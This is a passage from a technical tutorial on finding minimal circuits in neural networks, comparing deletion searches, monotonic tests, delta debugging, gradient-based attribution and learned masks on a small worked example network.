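This takes n tests. In the same order as before, the pass first removes neuron e. It keeps d because d cancels c, and it keeps c because without it d lowers the score on (1,1) to -1.5. It then removes a and keeps b, because no other remaining neuron detects AND. The pass returns {b, c, d}.

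No deletion order gives a smaller subcircuit. Neurons c and d cancel each other, so neither can be deleted alone, and the pass always keeps both plus whichever of a and b it tries last. The result is {a, c, d} or {b, c, d}, which has three neurons even though one would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this gap can be as wide as we like. Their network has one neuron that copies an input between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons whose contributions cancel. Removing any one of the three changes the output, but removing the cancelling pair together does not. With m such pairs, a search by single deletions keeps all 2m + 1 neurons, although one is enough. The same happens in their XOR network, where single deletions remove v6 but then cannot remove any of the remaining five parts.

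The automated search that Conmy and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small is also a single pass, but it removes connections instead of neurons, working back from the output towards the input. An important difference is that its test compares each candidate with the current subcircuit. The search removes a connection if cutting it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, however much divergence earlier cuts have already caused.

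Small increases can therefore add up. In the example network, removing a raises the average divergence over the four inputs to 0.023, and removing b as well raises it to 0.10. If the threshold is 0.09 per step, the pass deletes both neurons and ends with {c, d}, which never outputs 1. A limit of 0.09 on the total increase would have kept one of them.

#### Why a second pass can help

A neuron that the search can't remove at first may become removable later. Suppose the only test input is (1,1), where the example network outputs 1, and we try removing the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, e, setting each removed neuron to 0.

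| Neuron tried | Score without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | remove |
| b | -0.5 | keep |
| c | -2.5 | keep |
| d | 3.5 | remove |
| e | 3.5 | remove |

The pass returns {b, c}. But c was needed only to offset d, and b was needed only while d cancelled c. With d gone, removing either b or c alone doesn't break the circuit, so the result isn't quasi-minimal. This is why Hadad and colleagues say only that one pass "visits" a quasi-minimal circuit, not that it returns one.

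The remedy is to keep going until nothing changes:

```
REPEATED PASSES
C = the whole network
repeat:
    run one pass over the neurons still in C
until a pass removes nothing
return C
```

In this case the second pass removes b, and the third confirms that c has to stay. The last pass always tests every remaining neuron and removes none, so the final subcircuit is locally minimal. In the worst case each pass removes only one neuron, so the total is n + (n - 1) + ... + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 tests.

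| Search | Guaranteed result | Most tests, 31 neurons | Most tests, 86,016 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | 5 | 17 |
| One pass | Sufficient | 31 | 86,016 |
| Repeated passes | Locally minimal | 496 | about 3.7 billion |

The test counts for binary search leave out the extra test on the empty subcircuit. The difference in the number of tests matters most when each test is slow, as when a verification program has to cover a continuous region. As we would expect, Hadad and colleagues found that on a small digit-reading MLP, binary search finished sooner than a single pass but produced larger circuits. The two methods also work well together, because binary search can discard a large block of neurons in a few tests and a pass over the remainder can then remove what it missed.

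### When adding neurons never does harm

Deleting one neuron at a time gets stuck in the example network because the subcircuit {b, c} fails the faithfulness test, even though the smaller subcircuit {b} passes. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding neurons to a passing subcircuit never makes it fail.

With a monotonic test, one pass gives a subset-minimal result. Hadad and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the pass returns a subcircuit C, but some smaller subcircuit C' inside C also passes the test. Pick a neuron v that is in C but not in C'. When the pass tried removing v, the current subcircuit contained all of C and probably other neurons too. The subcircuit without v must have failed the test, or v would not be in C. But that subcircuit contains all of C', which passes, so a monotonic test would have passed it too, which is a contradiction.

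A second pass would therefore find nothing to remove. Binary search also becomes more reliable. A monotonic test switches from pass to failure only once along any order, so the search finds the smallest passing subcircuit in the sequence, whether it rounds up or down. But neither method is sure to find the smallest sufficient subcircuit overall. If one neuron could do alone what two others do together, a pass that tried removing the single neuron first would remove it and keep the other two.

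Monotonic tests are common in logic. For example, if a set of statements is contradictory, adding more statements cannot remove the contradiction. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) proves that three general forms of logical question are monotonic for similar reasons. Tests on neural networks are not guaranteed to be monotonic, because a neuron with a negative weight can cancel the effects of other neurons.

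#### What makes a test monotonic

Hadad and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough. The region from which removed neurons take their values must cover the region of test inputs, and any values that neurons can take separately must also be allowed in combination. The test must then hold for every input and every allowed combination.

To see why this works, suppose a subcircuit C passes, and add a neuron v to it. On a test input x, v now takes its own value on x. The removal region includes x, so v could already take this value when it was removed. Values combine freely, so v could take it alongside any allowed values of the other removed neurons. Every case that can arise for the larger subcircuit is therefore one that C already passed, so the larger subcircuit passes too.

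In the example network, only one condition holds. Setting removed neurons to 0 gives them the values they have on the input (0,0), so there is only one set of values and nothing to combine. But a region containing only (0,0) does not cover the other three inputs. This is why {a} passes, since c is fixed at 0 in that test, while {a, c} fails, since c can then be 1.

Copying all the removed values from one other input, whichever input that is, meets the covering condition but not the condition on combinations. The subcircuit {a, b} passes because c and d are copied from the same input and cancel. If we add c to the subcircuit, c is computed from the current input while d is still copied from the other one. Then c can be 1 while d is 0, and {a, b, c} fails. The test on {a, b} didn't include that combination because no single input produces it.

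If each removed neuron can independently take any value it can reach, both conditions hold and the test is monotonic.

| Value of removed neurons | Monotonic | One pass returns | Smallest sufficient subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 3 neurons | 1 neuron |
| Mean over the four inputs | No | 3 neurons | 1 neuron |
| All from one other input, whichever it is | No | 4 neurons | 2 neurons |
| Each independently, any reachable value | Yes | 4 neurons | 4 neurons |

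These sizes are the same for every deletion order. The monotonic test is the only one here for which a single pass finds the smallest subcircuit the test accepts. This is because it rejects all the smaller ones, so the guarantee alone is a poor reason to choose that removal rule.

The proof of the two conditions assumes that every kept neuron has its original value on x, which is true when there is one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a kept neuron in a later layer also depends on the replaced values in earlier layers, so it may take a value that it never takes in the intact network. One way to restore the guarantee is to compute the allowed ranges layer by layer, so that each neuron's range includes every value it could produce when the neurons before it take any values in their own ranges. This test is even stricter, and the circuits that pass it may be larger.

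In their experiment on the digit network, which has two hidden layers, Hadad and colleagues met the covering condition by making the removal region slightly larger than the input region. But they took all removed values from one shared input, so the set-up does not guarantee free combination.

#### Deleting half the neurons at once

A monotonic test also makes it safe to discard large groups of neurons at once. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains and proves correct a method that Ulrich Junker proposed in 2004 for finding a subset-minimal set. The method splits the neurons into two halves and tests the first half alone. If the first half passes, the method discards the second. Otherwise, it searches the second half for the neurons needed alongside all of the first, then searches the first half for the neurons needed alongside those. It searches each half in the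 same way, splitting it until single neurons remain.

The saving depends on how many neurons have to stay. Under the monotonic rule, the example network keeps four of its five neurons, and the method uses seven tests after the initial check, compared with five for a single pass. It does better when a large network contains a small sufficient subcircuit, because one test can remove half the candidates.

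Without monotonicity, the method still runs but loses its guarantee. When removed neurons are set to 0, it returns {a} if the first half is {a, b}, but it can end with {a, c, d} if the first half is {a, c}, because that split separates c from d.

### Getting past a bad stopping point

Most published searches set removed neurons to zero, to a mean or to values from another input. None of these rules guarantees a monotonic test, but several methods can improve the result without changing the rule.

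#### Deleting pairs and groups

When no single neuron can be removed, we can try removing two at a time. The set {b, c, d} has only three pairs to test, and removing c and d together leaves {b}. In the XOR network, removing v2 and v3 together, then v4 and v5 together, leaves {v1}. Testing pairs takes the least computation after a pass of single deletions, when fewer neurons remain. A subcircuit of 20 neurons has 190 pairs, whereas confirming by brute force that it is subset-minimal takes more than a million tests.

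Removing pairs can also show how neurons work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares the effects of cutting one and two connections in transformers. If two connections form an OR gate, cutting one has little effect because the other still works. If they form an AND gate, cutting one does about as much damage as cutting both. If they contribute independently, cutting both does much more damage than cutting one. In the intact example network, a and b behave like an OR gate. Neurons c and d fit none of these patterns, since removing one does harm but removing both does not. A search that tests only single neurons would wrongly classify c and d as essential.

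Testing pairs will not find three neurons that cancel only as a group, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with their size. Software engineers face the same problem when they look for the part of a large input that makes a program crash. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe an algorithm called ddmin, which starts with large groups and moves to smaller ones. If we replace "still crashes" with "still passes the faithfulness test", it applies directly to neurons. *WDD* (2024) sets it out in three steps:

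1. Split the remaining neurons into groups, starting with two. If any group passes alone, keep only that group and start again.
2. Otherwise, try removing each group in turn. If the rest passes, continue without that group.
3. Otherwise, split the neurons into twice as many groups and return to step 1. Stop when every group is a single neuron.

One search of the example network sets removed neurons to 0 and starts with the groups {a, b} and {c, d, e}. The group {a, b} passes alone. The search then splits {a, b} and tests {a}, which also passes. It reaches a minimum subcircuit in two tests, without having to remove c or d alone.

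In general, Cleve and Zeller guarantee only local minimality, meaning that no single item can be removed from the result. Their method takes n² + 3n tests in the worst case, more than repeated passes need, and about log2 n in the best case. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity among the core assumptions of this family of methods and notes that some test cases still give inconsistent results in practice.

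Grouping related elements can greatly reduce the number of tests. Cleve and Zeller looked for the one change that had broken the debugger GDB among 8,721 changes to its code. The algorithm needed 470 tests when it grouped changes without regard to their content, 289 when it grouped them by file and directory, and 97 when it grouped them by function.

Similar incoming weights are one possible reason to group neurons. In the example network, c and d have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing ones. If we treat them as one unit, a subcircuit passes whenever it contains a or b, so the test becomes monotonic even when removed neurons are set to 0. One pass over the four units then always ends with a single neuron.

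#### Trying several orders

The search can also be run several times with different orders, keeping the smallest result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides some evidence that the results will differ. The search by Conmy and colleagues has to process a layer's attention heads in some order, although the heads work in parallel. In that paper, changing the order produced different circuits of similar quality. Conmy and colleagues had already noticed that the order affected their results in one case.

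Restarts suit binary search because each run needs few tests. In the example network, a random order yields a single-neuron subcircuit with probability 8/120, or 1 in 15, so ten random orders have about an even chance of finding one. The ten runs take 20 to 30 tests in total, plus one on the empty subcircuit. A well-chosen order, perhaps based on the network's weights and gradients, may avoid many of these tests.

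Restarting with a different order does not fix the problem when components are deleted one at a time. All 120 orders keep c and d, and they differ only in which of a or b they also keep. If repeated runs all return circuits of the same size, this may mean only that they are all stuck in the same way.

#### Scanning from the small end

Binary search can miss a small subcircuit even when the removal order contains one. To avoid this, we can start with the empty subcircuit, add neurons back in reverse order of removal, and stop at the first subcircuit that passes. This is the smallest passing subcircuit in the sequence, and the last neuron added back is a breaking point.

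With the order e, d, c, a, b, the empty subcircuit fails and {b} passes, so the scan ends after two tests. The scan finds a single neuron whenever a or b comes last, which happens in 48 of the 120 orders. Binary search does so in 8 orders. The scan takes one more test than the number of neurons in the subcircuit it finds. A subcircuit of 100 neurons in a network of 86,016 would take 101 tests, more than binary search but far fewer than one pass of single deletions.

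A poor order can still produce a large result. If the removal order is a, b, e, c, d, the scan adds back d, c and e before it reaches b, and it returns {b, c, d, e}. A pass of single deletions then removes e, and a pass of pair deletions removes c and d.

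## Using weights and gradients to choose what goes first

Binary search on the example network finds a single neuron for only 8 of the 120 possible removal orders, so a random order is unlikely to find one. The trained network's weights and gradients can guide the choice of order, and both take little compute to obtain. Gradients are the rates at which the output changes as each neuron's value changes. An attribution score uses the weights, the gradients or both to estimate how much removing each neuron or connection would change the output. The search then removes those with the lowest scores first.

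### How the order shapes the result

A deletion search that tries to remove a strong neuron first may succeed, and then have to keep several weak ones that together do the same job. If it tries the weak neurons first, it can remove them all and keep the strong one. Trying strong neurons last therefore tends to give small subcircuits.

A good order also puts the dispensable neurons first, so a search can discard many of them in one test. For example, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sorts a language model's connections by attribution score, then runs a binary search for the smallest top-scoring set that reaches the target.

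In the example network, all eight successful orders begin by removing c and d. But removing either one alone flips an output, so a score computed for one neuron at a time may well rank both as too important to remove first.

### Weight size

The simplest score is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. If neuron i has the outgoing weights w_i, its score is

s_i = ‖w_i‖,

the square root of the sum of their squares. For a single connection, the score is the absolute value of its weight. Computing it takes no runs of the network at all.

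In the example network, a and b score 1, c and d score 3, and e scores 5. If we break ties alphabetically, the removal order is a, b, c, d, e. Binary search fails when it removes a and b together, succeeds when it removes a alone, and returns {b, c, d, e}. It keeps e, which is never active, because e has the largest weight.

Weight size also depends on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the function. If we multiply a's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network still computes the same function, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. But a's score falls from 1 to 0.1.

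Trained networks also contain large weights that do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues multiplied the model's weight matrices together to get about 331 million "virtual weights", each the direct effect of one unit on another. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does little harm because other parts of the network reliably counteract it. They attribute such interference to the network compressing many connections into few dimensions.

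One study measured two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how far removing it would move the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss on text), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing weights by size instead raised the loss more at every level of removal. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were among the helpful ones. A virtual weight is a product of matrices, not a parameter that can be deleted, so these percentages don't apply to a plain MLP, but weight size is an unreliable guide there too.

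### Activations and gradients

We can correct the mistake with e by multiplying each outgoing weight by the neuron's average activation:

s_i = average of |h_i| × ‖w_i‖,

where h_i is the value of neuron i. This takes one forward pass per input (a forward pass is an ordinary run of the network), and rescaling a neuron no longer changes its score. Neurons a and b now score 0.25, c and d score 1.5, and e scores 0. With the order e, a, b, c, d, binary search removes e and a, fails when it also removes b, and returns {b, c, d}.

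This score sees only as far as the next layer. A neuron can push hard on a later neuron that is switched off, or on one that the output ignores. Gradients cover the rest of the path. Let M be the number we want to preserve, such as the score z, and let r_i be the value that neuron i takes when we remove it. Then

effect of removing i ≈ (r_i - h_i) × ∂M/∂h_i.

This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which follows the tangent to M at the neuron's current value, ignoring any curvature. The attribution score is the average size of this estimate over the inputs. In the example network, z is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so the gradient of z with respect to each neuron is its outgoing weight. With removed neurons set to 0, the scores and the result {b, c, d} are the same as before.

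Gradients are attractive because one backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes all of them at once. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of removing each component on a pair of inputs. Measuring these effects directly would take a separate forward pass per component, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

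Some choices of M make the gradient useless for ranking neurons. If M is the final decision, the gradient is 0 almost everywhere, because a tiny change in z rarely carries it across the threshold. If M is the KL divergence from the full network, every neuron scores 0, because the divergence is at its minimum when the network is intact and the gradient there is 0. Turner and colleagues instead use the curvature at that point. For a network with one yes-or-no probability p, their estimate for neuron i is ½p(1 - p)(w_i h_i)². On the input (1,1), the estimate for removing neuron a is 0.075, close to the true divergence of 0.090.

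Averaging signed effects can also cancel them out. Suppose removed neurons take their values from another input and we average over all 16 pairs of inputs in the example network. Each change from x to x' has a matching change from x' to x with the opposite sign, so the signed effects of every neuron average to 0. If we take absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do, a and b score 0.375 and c and d score 1.5.

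*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient scores with measured effects for connections in a transformer. The scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large. Errors in the scores affect a ranking only when they change the order. Saturation, cancellation and redundancy are three common causes of such errors.

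### Saturation and path-averaged gradients

Saturation occurs when the network responds weakly at a neuron's current value but strongly at other values. The gradient measures only the response at the current value. In the example network, if we treat x1 and x2 as neurons in an earlier layer and move both from 0 to 1, the score rises from -0.5 to 1.5. But at (0,0), a and b are switched off, while c and d cancel, so the gradients with respect to x1 and x2 are both 0 and the estimated change is 0. If we start from (1,1) instead, both gradients are 2 and the estimated total is 4, twice the true change.

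Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path between the two inputs:

s_i = (r_i - h_i) × average of ∂M/∂h_i at m points along the path.

On the way from (0,0) to (1,1), each gradient is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second half, so each averages 1. The two estimates add up to 2, equal to the change in z. *SAGE* (2024) recommends this method for the zero-gradient problem. The method takes m times as long as a single gradient estimate.

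These scores describe a neuron's share of a combined change, which differs from the effect of changing that neuron alone. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 stays at 0 leaves z at -0.5, although x1 received a score of 1. We could follow a separate path for each neuron, but that would take several gradients per neuron, while a single forward pass exactly measures the effect of removing the neuron.

The same objection applies to some second-order corrections. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how the curve bends:

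effect ≈ δ × M' + ½δ² × M'',

where δ is the change in the neuron's value and M' and M'' are the first and second derivatives of M. Let M be the probability of output 1 on the input (1,1) in the example network, using the logistic function as before.

| Neuron removed | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | -0.149 | -0.197 | -0.195 |
| c | -0.447 | -0.874 | -0.635 |
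| d | +0.447 | +0.021 | +0.171 |

The correction is very accurate for a, whose removal changes z by only 1. For c it overshoots and is worse than no correction, because removing c changes z by 3, and the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide that far away. Splitting the change into two steps and correcting each one gives -0.705, which is closer.

Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in language models. They compared estimated and measured effects for the five most influential components on each task, and expressed the average error as a share of the range of measured effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, first-order estimates were off by 7% to 69%. On one task in GPT-2, the single-step correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and five steps reduced it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced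 it to 18%.

However, the correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, so for ranking single neurons, direct measurement takes less compute and is exact. The gains were also small, between 2% and 7%, for neurons measured after their nonlinear function, which is where an MLP's hidden neurons are usually measured. In a plain ReLU network there is even less to correct, because each ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Its second derivative is 0 except at the corner, which causes the error.

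It is better to measure a few selected components exactly and use the errors in their gradient scores to adjust the scores of the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which takes this approach, reports that a small number of components account for most of the error in gradient scores, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task.

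### Cancellation and second-order scores

A neuron's positive and negative effects can cancel in its score. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 through one later neuron and lowers it by 9 through another, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the negative effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 - 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues found that such errors hide important components in transformers. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This adds one backward pass per layer.

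Effects can also cancel between neurons, as with c and d. Turner and colleagues found a natural case in their transformer. One feature is active on newlines, but its largest positive incoming weights are from inputs that encode the token's position in the text. A second set of positional inputs arrives through attention and almost exactly offsets the first, so together they act as a roughly constant bias. Looking at either set alone would suggest that position controlled the feature.

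The classic second-order methods can represent this kind of cancellation. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, set out the shared idea. If training has reached a minimum of the error E, the first derivatives are 0, and changing the weights by small amounts δ_1, δ_2 and so on raises the error by about

½ Σ_i Σ_j δ_i H_ij δ_j,

where H_ij is the second derivative of E with respect to weights i and j. Optimal Brain Damage, the method from 1990, keeps only the terms with i = j. Removing weight w_i means a change of -w_i, so its score is

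s_i = ½H_ii w_i².

Optimal Brain Surgeon also keeps the other terms, but uses them to adjust the remaining weights after each removal, so the result is no longer a subcircuit of the trained network.

For the example network, let E be the average squared difference between the pruned and original scores z. The Optimal Brain Damage scores of the outgoing weights are 0.25 for a and b, 4.5 for c and d, and 0 for e. The order is again e, a, b, c, d, and the search again returns {b, c, d}. The Optimal Brain Damage scores omit the terms with i ≠ j, which capture interactions between weights. For c and d these terms add -9, so removing both gives E = 4.5 + 4.5 - 9 = 0. For a and b they add 0.5, so removing both gives E = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.

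Yu and colleagues use these pair terms to choose a set of weights to remove at once. Trying every set would take too long, so they start with one set and swap weights in and out as long as this lowers the estimated error. Swapping can also stop before it reaches the best set. If we start by removing a, b and e, which have the three lowest individual scores, the estimated error is 1, and any single swap raises it to at least 2.5, but removing c, d and e gives an estimated error of 0. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from many different sets.

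Sophisticated scores sometimes do worse than weight size, possibly because they ignore interactions. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) found that scores based on Taylor estimates failed when many parameters were removed at once, and that weight size worked better. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) found that first-order scores for pruning networks early in training rarely beat simple baselines, even on the quantities they were meant to preserve. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), the second-order formula strictly holds only for small changes and for one removal at a time, with the second derivatives recomputed after each.

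### Redundancy and re-scoring

Measuring each neuron's effect exactly solves the problem of saturation but not redundancy. If we remove the example network's neurons one at a time and count the wrong outputs, a, b and e score 0, while c and d score 1. The duplicates a and b score 0 because removing one leaves the other in place. With ties broken alphabetically, the order is a, b, e, c, d. Binary search again tries to remove a and b together, and returns {b, c, d, e}, the same result as ordering by weight size.

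Recomputing the scores after each deletion fixes this. Once a is removed, removing b produces a wrong output, so b's score rises from 0 to 1. Neuron e still scores 0 and is removed next. No other single neuron can then be removed without making the output wrong, so the search ends with {b, c, d}.

| Score | a and b | c and d | e | Search returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1 | 3 | 5 | {b, c, d, e} |
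| Activation × weight | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | {b, c, d} |
| Gradient × change in activation | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | {b, c, d} |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0 | {b, c, d} |
| Wrong outputs, measured once | 0 | 1 | 0 | {b, c, d, e} |
| Wrong outputs, measured after each deletion | changes | changes | changes | {b, c, d} |

Re-scoring every remaining neuron before each deletion takes up to n(n + 1)/2 measurements for a layer of n neurons, or about 2.1 million for a layer of 2,048.

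In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) directly compare two ways of choosing which MLP neurons to remove first. They trained networks with two hidden layers to add numbers modulo 31, where 20 + 15 gives 4, and pruned the first hidden layer without retraining. One procedure removed neurons in order of outgoing weight size. The other measured how much removing each remaining neuron would raise the error on the training sums, removed the neuron that raised it least, and repeated. The table gives the number of neurons left just before accuracy on unseen sums fell below 95%, averaged over five networks of each kind.

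| Training method | Neurons in layer | Kept, re-scored deletion | Kept, weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 70 | 88 |
| Equalised | 256 | 155 | 215 |
| Standard | 2,048 | 73 | 143 |
| Equalised | 2,048 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Decaying gain | 2,048 | 18 | 18 |

Equalised training gives every neuron in the layer a learning signal of the same strength, and the neurons end up with nearly equal outgoing weights. Weight size is then almost no help in identifying the neurons the computation needs, and the search keeps ten times as many neurons. In the networks with a decaying gain, each neuron has a multiplier that training pushes towards 0 unless the neuron is useful. Training has therefore already separated the useful neurons from the rest, so weight size works as well as re-scoring and requires no measurements.

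Even the re-scored results may not be minimum circuits, because the procedure removes only one neuron at a time. Across the five standard networks with 2,048 neurons, it kept between 33 and 98 neurons. The test also checks whether the sums are correct, not whether they match the original network's outputs, so it differs slightly from a test of sufficiency.

### Cheap rankings on trained networks

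In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on a graph neural network whose ideal circuit was known in advance. This kind of network updates a value at each point of a graph using the values of its neighbours, and here the update rules were small MLPs. They trained the network to carry out two steps of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, which repeatedly sets each point's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting link. According to earlier theory, 10 of the network's 18,240 connections would be enough.

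Ordering the connections by weight size, gradient estimates or integrated gradients with 20 steps led to a 10-connection circuit in each case. Run alone, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing it from the network raised the error above 21,000. Ordering by the gradient of the error with respect to each weight led to a larger circuit, with 12 connections. This gradient measures how sensitive the error is to a small change in a weight, but it doesn't account for the weight's size, which determines how big a change removal would be.

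This result is encouraging, but the network's connections were easy to rank because training penalised large weights and gradually pruned it. The smallest circuit that He and colleagues extracted had 73 connections after 1,000 rounds of training, 31 after 2,000 and 10 after 3,000. On a denser network with 99,712 connections, trained on seven graph problems at once, weight size did worse than the gradient-based scores on most problems. Weight size ranks the connections the same way for every problem, so it cannot identify the ones that a particular problem uses. The plain weight gradient, which had done worst on the first network, often did best on this one.

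He and colleagues also changed the method for building a circuit from ranked connections. Keeping only the top-scoring connections can leave some with no route from the input or to the output. At each step, their method takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, finds the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score, and adds that whole path. An efficient algorithm can find the path because an MLP has no loops. Since the method adds only whole paths, every connection in the circuit can affect the output.

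*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) shows more clearly the drawback of relying on a ranking alone. The paper is mainly about training a program to do the pruning, but it also compares two existing methods on ten behaviours of GPT-2 Small. One is the search by Conmy and colleagues, which measures the effect of cutting each connection. The other builds a circuit from integrated-gradient scores without further measurement. The table gives the smallest circuit each method found that removed at least 90% of the KL divergence left by an empty circuit.

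| Behaviour | Connections, measured search | Forward passes | Connections, gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year in a date range | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 |
| Name of the person who receives an object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Argument names in code comments | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | target not reached with 3,000 |

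Once the scores are computed, choosing connections by rank needs no forward passes. The ranking does about as well as the measured search for behaviours that depend on a few strong connections, but needs several times as many connections for other behaviours. The measured search failed too on one behaviour outside the table, naming a country's capital, where it recovered at most 72%.

Khadka's own program started from the 3,000 connections with the highest scores, about a tenth of the total, and removed more while checking the effect. Between 30% and 50% of the connections in its final circuits scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting these lower-ranked connections made the circuit less faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. So gradient scores work much better for discarding most of a network than for choosing the last few parts.

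### A combined procedure

These results suggest using gradients for the early cuts and measurements for the late ones:

```
RANK, CUT, RE-SCORE, FINISH
C = the whole network
batch = half the removable neurons, rounded down
while batch is at least 1:
    score the neurons in C, using gradients computed in C
    if C without its lowest-scoring batch passes:
        remove that batch from C
        batch = the smaller of batch and half of C, rounded down
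    otherwise: batch = batch / 2, rounded down
run repeated passes of single deletions, lowest score first
try removing pairs, starting with those that cancel most
```

The test always compares C with the original network, so that small errors cannot build up from one cut to the next. Re-scoring inside the loop updates the ranking to account for the neurons already removed. If every cut passed, ten rounds would reduce the 86,016 neurons of the Llama experiment to 84. Repeatedly deleting single neurons would then take at most 3,570 tests, and there would be 3,486 pairs to try. By comparison, one pass of single deletions over the whole set would take 86,016 tests.

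The early cuts should leave a margin, because neurons that work together can have low individual scores. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, using GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the person who receives an object. A gradient ranking alone took 4 seconds but dropped attention heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. Training a mask (numbers that set how much of each connection to keep) took 2,921 seconds. When a loose gradient cut came first, mask training kept those heads and the whole process took 1,579 seconds. Measured against a circuit that researchers had found by hand, accuracy was 0.698 for the ranking alone, 0.772 for the mask alone and 0.759 for the combination. In the procedure above, a stricter faithfulness test during the early cuts would provide a similar margin.

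On the example network, the first batch contains e and a, and removing them leaves {b, c, d}, which passes. After re-scoring, b has the lowest score, but removing it makes the subcircuit fail, as does removing c or d alone. The pair terms in the second-order formula are -9 for c and d, -1.5 for b and d, and +1.5 for b and c, so the search next removes c and d together. This leaves {b}, which passes, and the last of the six tests confirms that the empty subcircuit fails.

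## Learning which neurons to keep

A deletion search decides on one neuron or one small group at a time, so it has trouble with neurons like c and d in the example network, which can only be removed together. The alternative is to consider all the neurons at once. Each neuron gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the masks to make most of them 0 while keeping the output close to the original. Rounding each mask to 0 or 1 then gives a subcircuit.

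### What the masks minimise

Let h_i be the value of neuron i, m_i its mask and r_i the value that the removal rule gives it. In the masked network, the neuron passes on

m_i h_i + (1 - m_i) r_i.

A mask of 1 keeps the neuron, a mask of 0 removes it, and anything in between blends the two values. The same formula works for connections. We then choose the masks that minimise

mismatch + λ × size.

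The mismatch measures how far the masked network's output is from the full network's, for example by squared difference or KL divergence, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a neuron. One forward and one backward pass compute the gradient for every mask, so the compute per training step hardly depends on the number of masks.

Two measures of size are common. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero masks, which is the number we care about. But lowering a mask from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't change the count, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty adds up the mask values, so its slope is constant. *SafeSeek* (2026) uses L1 to search language models for the parts behind their safety behaviour. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out the drawback that L1 reaches zero by shrinking values, whereas L0 penalises all nonzero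 values equally. L1 therefore lowers the masks of useful neurons too.

Some methods add a third term. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to networks that process sound. Its objective also rewards masks when the part of the network they leave out performs badly. In the example network this would favour {a, b} over {a}, because the other four neurons still compute AND without a.

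### Masks on the example network

Suppose removed neurons take the value 0 and the mismatch is the squared error in the score z, summed over the four inputs. For the example network this is

9(m_c - m_d)² + (2 - m_a - m_b - 3(m_c - m_d))².

The first term comes from the input (1,0) and the second from (1,1). The masks of c and d appear only as a difference. If we lower both by the same amount, the error stays the same and the penalty falls, so we can remove the two neurons together. Single deletion can't do this. The mask of neuron e doesn't appear in the error, so any penalty removes that neuron.

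With an L0 penalty, the total cost of a subcircuit is its squared error plus λ for each neuron.

| Subcircuit | Squared error | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 2 | Cost at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five neurons | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| {b, c, d} | 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 13 |
| {a, c} | 13 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| {a} or {b} | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| No hidden neurons | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

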